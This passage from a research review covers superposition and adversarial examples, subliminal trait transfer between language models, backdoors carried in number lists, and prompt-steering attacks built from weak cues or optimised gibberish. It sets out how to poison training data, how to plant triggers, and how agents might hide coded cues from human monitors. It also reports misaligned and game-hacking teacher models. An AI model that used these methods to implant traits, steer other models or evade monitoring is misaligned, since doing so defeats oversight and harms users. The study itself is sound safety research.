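The two studies may not conflict. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues find that hard tasks push networks towards fewer features. Neither study measures interference in ResNet-18 either, and a layer could hold more features and still be safer if the harmful overlaps between them were small. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition, because they have only proxies.

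### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues avoid having to estimate features by studying the last step of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. Their toy task resembles the five-class example. The input contains evidence for $k$ classes, the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network has to pass everything through $m$ dimensions:

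$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h$$

Because the task has an exact rule, the correct answer could be recomputed after every attack. An attack counted only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

Let $w_j$ be the direction for class $j$, which is a row of $W_d$. Suppose that an attacker wants class $t$ to overtake class $s$. The difference between their scores is $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e x$, so the most effective change of a given $\ell_2$ size is

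$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

In the pentagon, this gives changes proportional to −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12 for classes 1 to 5. Changing the unrelated classes 3 and 5 has more effect than changing the two classes the attacker cares about. The attacker can't reduce the evidence for class 5 because the example has none, but changing the other classes in these proportions produces a tie with a total change of about 0.093. If the five directions were at right angles, the attacker would need a change of 0.141, and class 2 would then actually have as much evidence as class 1.

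The attacks that PGD found closely matched those the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, the similarity was zero.

The match between the formula and PGD's attacks confirms that one can predict the attack from the geometry, but it does not show that overlap makes the network vulnerable. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so its attacks should closely match the formula even in a network with no superposition.

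The experiments that vary the compression are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also measured the share of inputs classified correctly under attack as they packed more classes into the same space:

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
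|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Within each row, the number of classes rises with the compression, and a task with more classes may be easier to attack regardless of compression. Comparing the two rows helps separate these effects. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The second network was far more robust despite having more classes to tell apart, so compression seems to cause most of the drop. The extra dimensions may also help in some other way, since the network with 5 dimensions was more robust at most levels of compression.

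In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

### Why some of these attacks transfer

The same attack can work on two networks if they arrange their features in the same way. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best attack either. Networks that differ only by a rotation should therefore be vulnerable to the same inputs.

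To test this, they varied which features tended to occur together in the training data. Training tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

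The 5% result helps separate superposition from non-robust features. All the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, and every clue in that data was legitimate. Attacks still worked on the network they were made for but mostly failed on others, so they must have exploited how each network stored its features. Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples could have a similar origin, although nobody has shown this.

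With strongly correlated data, however, superposition and the theory of Ilyas and colleagues both predict that networks trained on similar data will share weaknesses. We therefore can't use high transfer between real image classifiers to distinguish the two explanations.

### What happened in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed the image towards each class and compared the results with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left out the original class and the class the attack moved the image towards, since those would match automatically.

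The table combines several of their results. Interference is the average overlap between class directions, where 0 means the directions are at right angles. The attack could change each colour value by up to 2 levels.

| Dimensions | Interference | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
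| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the bottleneck widened, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. One of these architectures, ResNet-50, stayed at least 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every width, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks does not explain the trend.

Part of the trend follows from the arithmetic, however. Let $J$ be the derivative of the bottleneck's activations with respect to the image, and let $W$ hold the class directions. The measured and predicted patterns are then

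$$W(J\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad W(w_t - w_s).$$

Both multiply the same matrix by a list of $m$ numbers. When $m=2$, any attack that moves the image from one class towards another has few ways to depart from the prediction, many fewer than when $m=10$, so the correlation will tend to be high.

The last column of the table is more troubling for the theory, because widening the bottleneck removed about four fifths of the interference but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% survived the attack with 2 dimensions and 15% with 10. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve as the bottleneck widened. But removing most of the interference from the last layer still did not make the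 network robust.

The bottleneck affects only the final step, so the earlier layers could still contain plenty of interference. Testing that would require reducing overlap throughout the network without adding dimensions or lowering accuracy. Shi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this is possible.

Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without an explicit bottleneck. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, can make a network use fewer of its dimensions. Increasing it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation between the attacks and the predicted pattern from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary training techniques may create vulnerabilities by accident. But for this experiment they report only how well the geometry predicts the attacks, not whether attacks became easier.

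### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it. An attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. That weakness may be interference when a network has too few dimensions for its features, and something else when it has enough.

The linear digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked supports this view, because it has no hidden layer where features would have to share dimensions. Gorton and Lewis go further than Stevinson and colleagues and suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. The vision transformer results make that harder to believe, at least for superposition among the classes in the last layer.

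### Language models

Language models are a natural place to study superposition because their output layers score far more tokens than they have dimensions. But the September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues reports no experiment that changes superposition in a language model and measures how easily crafted inputs fool it. The survey bases its conclusions about adversarial vulnerability on toy networks and image classifiers. Controlled examples link superposition to this vulnerability, but how common or important the link is in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

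The closest evidence concerns training data. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Minegishi and colleagues, whose 2026 study the survey describes, propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In five models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families, data that caused this wider misbehaviour activated features closer to harmful ones than data that did not cause it.

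They then used the geometry to filter a mixed set of secure and insecure code, removing the half closest to toxic features before fine-tuning a small Gemma model. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing the same amount of data at random produced. This suggests that overlap between features can have practical effects in language models. But using another language model to filter out the bad examples worked about as well, so the harmful examples may have been recognisable from the text alone.

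## Language models: linked tokens and stacked cues

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and gives every possible next token a probability. Text that looks irrelevant to a person can change these probabilities a great deal, whether it appears in the training data or in the prompt.

This influence may come from a bias rather than a covert encoding. A language model has such a bias when some feature of the text shifts its answers, although nobody stored a message there. In CycleGAN, by contrast, one generator encodes a signal that the other learns to decode. An attacker can exploit either, but a bias gives control only over the answers it affects.

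### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often fine-tune one model, the student, by training it further on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these answers and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

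Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher in this test was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

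Two tests make it unlikely that the filters missed some subtle reference to owls. A meaningful reference should work on any model, but students built on a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably acquire the preference. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, its favourite animal did not change.

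### Why the student needs the same starting weights

Cloud and colleagues prove that imitation alone can transmit a trait. The argument is shortest for a squared-error loss. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$ to those weights. Let $J$ be the derivative of the network's outputs on some unrelated input with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs on that input then change by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, and a student that learns to copy them moves its weights in the direction $\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

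$$\Delta^\top\left(\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta\right) = \varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the trait whatever the input, unless the teacher's change left those outputs unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so a positive overlap is not guaranteed. The proof covers only a single, very small step, so it explains why transfer can happen but not why it was so large in the owl result.

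Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, examined the role of starting weights in small networks. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student on only random noise to match three extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. The student could then classify digits with 64% accuracy. When they averaged the outputs of two teachers with different starting weights, the student's accuracy fell to 35%, although the averaged outputs carried at least as much information about the digits. Shared starting weights therefore seem to help the student decode the teacher's outputs, even though nobody designed the encoding.

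In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations, on average, in a particular direction. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Adding the direction without the instruction was enough to transfer the preference. Fine-tuning shifted the student's own activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

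On this account, the direction for cats also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. The student can imitate those numbers best by acquiring the direction, and the preference for cats comes with it. This would explain why some traits do not transfer. For four animals, adding the direction never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred to a student. In these experiments the effect appeared only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, so it may depend partly on the training method.

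Subliminal learning therefore looks more like a side effect than a code. Nobody trains the teacher to encode a preference for owls in its numbers, and the student cannot detect the preference when it sees those numbers in a prompt. The student acquires the trait only because training makes it reproduce the side effects of having that trait.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

A preference for owls is a simple, harmless trait that a one-line instruction can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. This is a simple backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They then trained a student on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with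 female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. For female names that were not in the teacher's training data, the rate was 20.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Training on numbers from teachers steered in random directions did not raise the rate.

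In both experiments behind these figures, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, not just from the tokens the teacher wrote. An attacker who plants text on the web can supply only written tokens. A version of the French backdoor did pass through written numbers alone, but it took 4.5 million lists of them. Skills may need less data. A student's accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after fine-tuning on 11,000 ordinary written answers from a teacher trained to count letters.

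The attacker also needs a teacher that shares the victim's base model. This is an obstacle mainly when the model is closed, since anyone can download the weights of an open one.

Mixing in clean data may not be a reliable defence. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminates the transfer. But in its own experiments, which add a backdoor trigger to the number lists, a fixed set of poisoned examples became more effective as the amount of clean data grew. The paper also describes a study that implanted a political bias in a Qwen model by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 training examples.

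Finding the cause of a bad behaviour afterwards would be difficult. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even engineers who correctly traced the behaviour to the responsible data might see no connection between the two.

### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that the numbers matter because some of them are linked to particular animals inside the model. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A teacher that favours "owl" would then write certain numbers slightly more often, and a student that learned to write those numbers would come to favour "owl".

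They trace these links to the last step of a language model, where it turns its final activations $h$ into probabilities. Each token $t$ has a fixed output vector $u_t$, and

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t^\top h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s^\top h}}.$$

A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of dimensions in $h$, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, much like features in superposition. Adding $c\,u_{\text{owl}}$ to $h$ changes the score of the token "087" by $c\,u_{087}^\top u_{\text{owl}}$. The model therefore cannot set every token's probability independently, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

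To find numbers linked to animals, researchers told the model Qwen-2.5 7B to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability where the model would answer "owl". They then reversed the experiment by telling the model to love that number. "You love the number 23" raised the probability of the model naming the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. With 087, "owl" rose from 1% to one of the five most likely tokens. The owl result is much less impressive than the cat result, since the fifth most likely token can still have a low probability.

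This method steers the model with one harmless-looking sentence in the prompt and requires no training. It worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the same 18. Both methods failed for some of the same animals, including dogs and lions. For most animals, the linked numbers appeared unusually often in the training data that the corresponding teacher model generated.

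A further test suggests that linked tokens only partly explain how the trait is transferred. If they carry the trait and are usually improbable, preventing the teacher from writing improbable tokens should block the transfer. When Zur and colleagues excluded every token with probability below 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%, still well above the original 12%.

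### Does the output layer explain the link?

The softmax bottleneck forces most pairs of tokens to overlap, but only slightly. By the bound on overlapping directions that Shi and colleagues review, 100,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions must have a typical overlap between two output vectors of at least roughly 0.015, where 1 means the vectors are identical. This limit doesn't require a strong link between 23 and cats in particular, so either training must have brought the two closer together or the link must arise elsewhere in the network. The prompt also puts the number into the model's input, and the number has to pass through every layer before it can affect the output.

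Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the output vectors predict the effect, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model. For each animal, Velmurugan correlated the similarity between the animal's and each number's output vectors with how likely the model was to name the animal after a prompt about loving that number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.108 in the one with 70 billion. Squaring these suggests that this similarity accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the small model and 1% in the large one, so it is a poor predictor in both.

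Velmurugan also ran pairs of number prompts and copied the activations at the answer position from one run into the other. Activations copied halfway through the larger model strongly influenced the final answer, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean complete control. In the smaller model the coefficient was 0.04. The larger model apparently forms the link between number and animal long before the output layer.

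How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Two small Qwen models process "087" as three separate digits, and they showed no positive correlation between animals and three-digit numbers. Zur and colleagues got their main results from an older Qwen model.

Instruction training seems to matter more than the geometry of the output vectors. Chauhan and Shah compared two versions of a small Llama model, one trained to follow instructions and one not. The two models' output vectors were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.979. At least one number prompt raised the animal's probability for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-trained version, compared with 1 of 20 in the other. The simplest explanation is that a model without instruction training does not treat "you love" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah used an empty prompt as their baseline, so some of the increase could also come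 from the word "love" rather than from the number. They suggest next testing a neutral prompt that only states the number.

Entanglement also seems unnecessary for transfer through training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) found that the transfer depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removed the transfer. According to Blank and colleagues, the transfer survived when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled.

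*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar concentration when it compared each token's probability under biased and neutral instructions. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in owl data and 71% in data from a malicious teacher. The order of the numbers also matters. Shuffling them sharply reduces the transfer, even though every linked number remains in the data.

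The number prompt is best described as a bias in one model, since no training rewarded the model for using 23 to mean cats. The transfer through training is just as fragile. Schrodi and colleagues report that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it.

### Prompts built from weak cues

An attacker who uses a single number has to hope that a strong link exists. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) instead combine many weak cues. By choosing among harmless wordings, they can push a model's answer to a question almost as far as they like in either direction. They call this susceptibility model hypnosis.

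They begin with a prompt template, which is a text with several slots and a fixed set of options for each slot. A question follows that has nothing to do with the text. They used four kinds of template:

| Text before the question | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|
| A list of animals | 10 | 200 |
| A story about a walk, with paraphrased sentences | 20 | 10 |
| The same story, with typing errors | 20 | 6 |
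| Technical data about a web request | 12 | 6 |

Each template came with three questions, about whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. This gives 12 settings. The paraphrased story alone has $10^{20}$ versions, far too many to test.

For each setting, they ran 12,000 random versions through each of 16 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They recorded the log-odds of the answer, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible replies:

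$$\ell(s) = \log\frac{P(y^+ \mid s)}{P(y^- \mid s)}$$

A value of 0 means that the two replies are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They then fitted a model in which every option has its own score and the scores simply add up:

$$\hat\ell(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the option in slot $i$. The paraphrased story needs only 200 such scores. On prompts not used in fitting, the additive model typically explained about three quarters of the variation (median $R^2$ of about 0.75). It explained more for the technical data and less for typing errors.

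To steer the answer, they ranked versions by predicted log-odds, tested the 100 highest and the 100 lowest, and kept the most extreme of each. These prompts lay far outside the range of the random ones, but the predictions often still held.

The best example uses a six-sentence version of the story and the moral question. With the original wording, Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability. One paraphrase of the six sentences raised the probability of "yes" to 99.93%, and another lowered it to 0.000024%. All three versions describe a woman walking along a path and resting on a bench.

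The cues in this example are not very weak. The log-odds of "yes" rise by about 10 from the original to the "yes" version, so if the six sentences contributed equally, each new wording would multiply the odds of "yes" by about five. But "no" would usually remain the more likely answer if only one sentence changed, so a tester who tried one change at a time could easily miss the problem.

### Why chosen wording has so much more effect than random wording

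On average, the gap between the highest and lowest prompts was about 10 times the standard deviation among random prompts. Simple addition can produce a gap of this size without any especially powerful phrase. Suppose that each of $L$ slots shifts the log-odds independently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across its options. In a random prompt the shifts partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{L}$. Choosing the best of $M$ options in every slot gives a total of about $L\sigma c_M$, where $c_M$ is the average highest value among $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The gap relative to random variation is then

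$$\frac{2L\sigma c_M}{\sigma\sqrt{L}} = 2c_M\sqrt{L}.$$

For 20 sentences with ten paraphrases each, $c_M$ is about 1.54 and the ratio is about 14. The ratio ranges from about 9 to 17 across the four templates. This estimate does not come from Boix-Adsera and Tessler, but it is close to what they measured. It is somewhat high, partly because real prompts also vary in ways that the additive scores do not capture.

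A developer who tries a few hundred random rewordings might therefore find the model fairly stable and still miss the attack, as with random noise in images. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of slots, so longer prompts should give an attacker more control.

The measured effects were mostly spread out, as this explanation requires. In one paraphrased story, the influence was as spread out as if 17.6 of the 20 sentences had contributed equally, and in one animal list, as if 9.3 of the 10 animals had. The technical data was an exception, because a field reading "priority: 5" could account for much of the effect when the question was whether the model preferred 5 or 7.

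### Reasoning models

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering did not reliably protect models from irrelevant cues. Boix-Adsera and Tessler could often reverse the usual answer of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

They also tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Because the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, they could not read the answer's probability directly, so they sampled answers instead. To fit the scores, they ran between 2,500 and 12,000 random prompts once each. They then ran the most promising prompts repeatedly and measured the best of those on 100 new runs each.

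| Model | Cues | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | It is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | It prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors | The harm is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees that the harm is right | 8% | 76% |

These are black-box attacks, but the table does not show how often they work on closed models. For the first three rows, the researchers picked combinations where random prompts produced mixed answers. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every random prompt is harder to study, and its answers may be harder to change. The questions also had no correct answer in the prompt. Changing a model's answer between 5 and 7 is much easier than making it deny a fact it normally gets right or follow a harmful request, and none of the experiments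 tried either.

### Do the cues mean anything to the models?

The animals in the winning lists are related in meaning to the questions, and the models seem to respond to this even though the animals are not evidence for any answer. People have similar associations. The list that made Qwen2.5-32B answer "yes" to causing harm includes wasps, rats, vipers and vultures, while the "no" list includes penguins, red pandas and whales. Phi-4 claimed to be conscious when given a list with chimpanzees, dolphins and whales, and denied it when given one with hornets, locusts and pythons.

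It is much harder to see why a misspelling of "squirrel" should affect a moral judgement. The transfer results suggest that such cues depend more on the individual model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested whether the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts for each of the 16 open models moved the other models in the same direction. Animal lists did so significantly more often than chance, as did some of the paraphrases and technical data, but typing errors did not. Transfer was strongest within families of related models.

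This is a weak form of transfer. A pair of prompts passes the test if the second model is even slightly more likely to answer "yes" after the "yes" prompt, so half of all pairs would pass by chance. An attacker who needs to reverse an unfamiliar model's answer would succeed less often.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that the cues may be features rather than bugs, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for images, because each cue might be weakly associated with an answer across many models. The animal lists fit this explanation well, but the typing errors look more like the adversarial bugs that work on only one network. Both kinds of prompt exploit biases the models already had, since no one trained the models to write or read these cues.

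Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that AI agents could use stacked cues as a code, with one agent choosing wordings that push another towards a particular answer while a human monitor sees only an ordinary story. Such a code would be easy to write because the cues' scores add up. They present this as a theoretical risk and did not test whether agents would learn to do it.

They are also pessimistic about defences, partly because the effects of the animals stayed almost the same across 16 versions of the text around the list, even though the baseline answer shifted. However, this test did not change the cues themselves. A defence that rewrites the whole prompt would correct the typing errors and replace the attacker's paraphrases with its own. It might therefore work well against those cues, but it would do little about a list of animals, because the rewrite has to preserve the list's meaning.

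### Prompts that people cannot read

Prompts with stacked cues remain easy to read. Researchers have also produced prompts that look like gibberish to people but still work on models, and these seem much more like a secret language.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with an ordinary sentence, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search guided by gradients then replaced one token at a time, looking for a string $x$ that made models most likely to reproduce the original sentence $S$ when asked to translate it:

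$$\arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

The sums run over two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and several versions $t$ of the translation request. The results are full of code fragments, stray punctuation and words from other languages.

The researchers tested whether other models could understand these strings by replacing the background text of some questions with them and leaving the questions themselves in plain English. The table gives average accuracy for five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

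| Task | Original text | Shuffled words with exclamation marks | Optimised gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Easy mathematics problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The facts are invented, so the models can't answer from memory and must be getting information from the strings. But much of that information is easy to see. One gibberish problem still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all the necessary numbers. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, the models performed much worse. The researchers also found that the models give most weight to the surviving words and partly restore their order once they see the question.

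These models are therefore processing damaged English, not a covert encoding. The strings found by the search still work much better than shuffled words alone. The search may be arranging the words more helpfully or adding tokens that hint at the missing structure.

Their fine-tuning results need similar care. Models trained on 1,000 gibberish instructions with normal answers did about as well on general tests as models trained on the readable instructions. But Gemma-2-9B scored 58.2% when trained without any instructions, compared with 60.5% with either readable or gibberish ones, so most of its benefit evidently came from the answers. The gap was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 63.1% without instructions and 74.8% with gibberish.

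Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used a similar search with a different goal. They looked for a prompt that made a model continue in the same way as an ordinary prompt, whether or not it kept that prompt's words. They studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a small model they trained on children's stories so that every token would be a whole word.

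Removing one token at a time showed that a few tokens accounted for most of an optimised prompt's effect. As in ordinary prompts, these were mainly punctuation marks and nouns. For a story sentence about Tom playing in the grass, the optimised version was a string of mostly unrelated words that still included "Tom" and ended with a full stop. The optimised prompts relied more than ordinary ones on tokens rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned too little about such tokens, which could make these tokens unusually effective in the search.

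They also found that the models process optimised prompts differently from ordinary ones. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy using only a few of the model's activations. In the instruction-trained models, the predictions from the two kinds of prompt diverged in the middle layers and became similar again only in the last few.

The two studies differ partly because they searched for different things. A string that several models have to translate back into a particular sentence must keep most of that sentence's content, so it is likely to work on other models too. A string that only has to produce the right continuation in one model can use anything that model responds to, including rare tokens, so it is more likely to exploit a bias. Even these strings often keep a meaningful word or two.

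Melamed and colleagues propose using such a classifier to catch attacks before the model answers. This seems promising for gibberish, which contains rare tokens and produces unusual activations. The paraphrases that moved Qwen3-8B are ordinary sentences, so the classifier might have much less to detect in them.

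## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven cases. It leaves out universal perturbations, which are attacks on classifiers rather than signals that a network stores.

| Case | Origin of the signal | Did a network train to read it? | What attackers achieved | Has anyone removed it? | Robustness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail that CycleGAN hides in maps | Emerged from the cycle loss | Yes, the other generator | Steering to a chosen photograph | Partly | Noise sensitivity fell by 5% to 79%; optimised attacks untested |
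| Pictures hidden in other pictures | Engineers set the task and networks learned the code | Yes | Steering to a chosen picture | Yes, by filtering the carrier | Optimised attacks untested |
| Watermarks | Engineers set the task and networks learned the code | Yes | Steering (forgery) and disruption (removal) | Yes, attackers did | Does not apply, since removal is itself an attack |
| Non-robust features | Patterns in the training images | No | Steering to a chosen label | Partly, by adversarial training | Better, at some cost in accuracy |
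| Features in superposition | Compression during training | Later layers use it | Wrong answers that the geometry predicts | In toy networks, and mostly in the last layer of an image classifier | Attacks failed in toy networks; almost no change in the image classifier |
| Numbers linked to animals | By-product of training | No | Steering towards one preference | Partly, by leaving out certain tokens | Less of the preference reached the student |
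| Stacked cues in prompts | By-product of training | No | Steering to either of two answers | No | Untested |

Only the CycleGAN, hidden-picture and watermark cases involve covert encodings in the strict sense, where one network embeds a signal that another learns to decode. Attackers have steered models in the other cases too, so steering doesn't require a covert encoding.

The amount of control an attacker has over the output varies widely. Choosing between two answers takes 1 bit and choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10, while specifying a 256 by 256 colour photograph takes about 1.6 million bits before compression. Much of this difference exists simply because a classifier can't output a photograph, so it is fairer to compare CycleGAN with other networks that produce images. Attackers needed much larger changes to steer variational autoencoders than to steer CycleGAN, and they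 shifted the output of the face restorer GFPGAN only slightly. Neither comparison is well controlled, but both fit the idea that a decoder trained to read faint signals gives an attacker unusually fine control.

Nobody appears to have suppressed the code during training and then repeated an optimised attack for either CycleGAN or hidden pictures. The best evidence about removal therefore comes from classifiers, which contain no code in the strict sense.

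### Objectives that leave invisible changes unconstrained

One possible common cause is that training objectives rarely specify how a network should treat changes that people cannot see. CycleGAN's discriminator hardly penalises faint patterns, so the generators can store a photograph in them. An ordinary classifier's loss covers only the training images, so it does not directly control how the network classifies slightly altered versions of them.

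Generalising from CycleGAN, Chu and colleagues warn that when a loss passes one network's output through another, the first network may exploit the second one's susceptibility to adversarial examples. They recommend checking for this in GANs and in perceptual losses, which compare images by the activations they produce in another network.

The hidden channel may not be the whole explanation. Bashkirova and colleagues say that GANs do not hide information in this way when the discriminator also sees the correct label for each image, though they report no experiment on this. Pix2pixHD trains on matched pairs, which give its discriminator this kind of check, so closing the hidden channel should have made it robust if nothing else were involved. But Ruiz and colleagues disrupted it more easily than CycleGAN, although on a different task.

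The translator UNIT raises a similar doubt. Turning a label map into a video frame and back should not require any hiding, because the frame can visibly show everything in the label map. In this direction, the errors of CycleGAN and MUNIT grew in proportion to the added noise, as Bashkirova and colleagues expected for models that hide nothing, but UNIT was highly sensitive to the noise. It may have been hiding information without needing to, as CycleGAN did with cell nuclei, or there may be some other reason.

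The bigger problem with this explanation is that it fits almost any result, because every objective leaves something unconstrained. It can explain why a network can respond to invisible changes, but not why it does. CycleGAN responds to them because the cycle loss rewards it, and a classifier does partly because faint patterns predict labels. It is hard to see any comparable reward for letting a misspelled "squirrel" affect a moral judgement.

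### Pressure to store more than the space allows

Lack of space is a more specific explanation. A map has no visible place for most of a photograph's detail. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 has to score ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B has to score more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

Gorton and Lewis make the most ambitious case for this cause. They argue that superposition could explain six facts about adversarial examples:

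- Nearly all networks are vulnerable to them.
- The perturbations look like noise.
- They transfer between networks.
- Adversarial training is difficult and reduces accuracy.
- Adversarial training also makes networks easier to interpret.
- Networks can learn to classify clean images from attacked images whose labels look wrong.

The last of these is usually the main evidence for non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of circuits that are also useful on clean images, so a new network can learn from them. But this would work only if the new network's features interfered in a similar way. In toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, that depended on correlations in the data.

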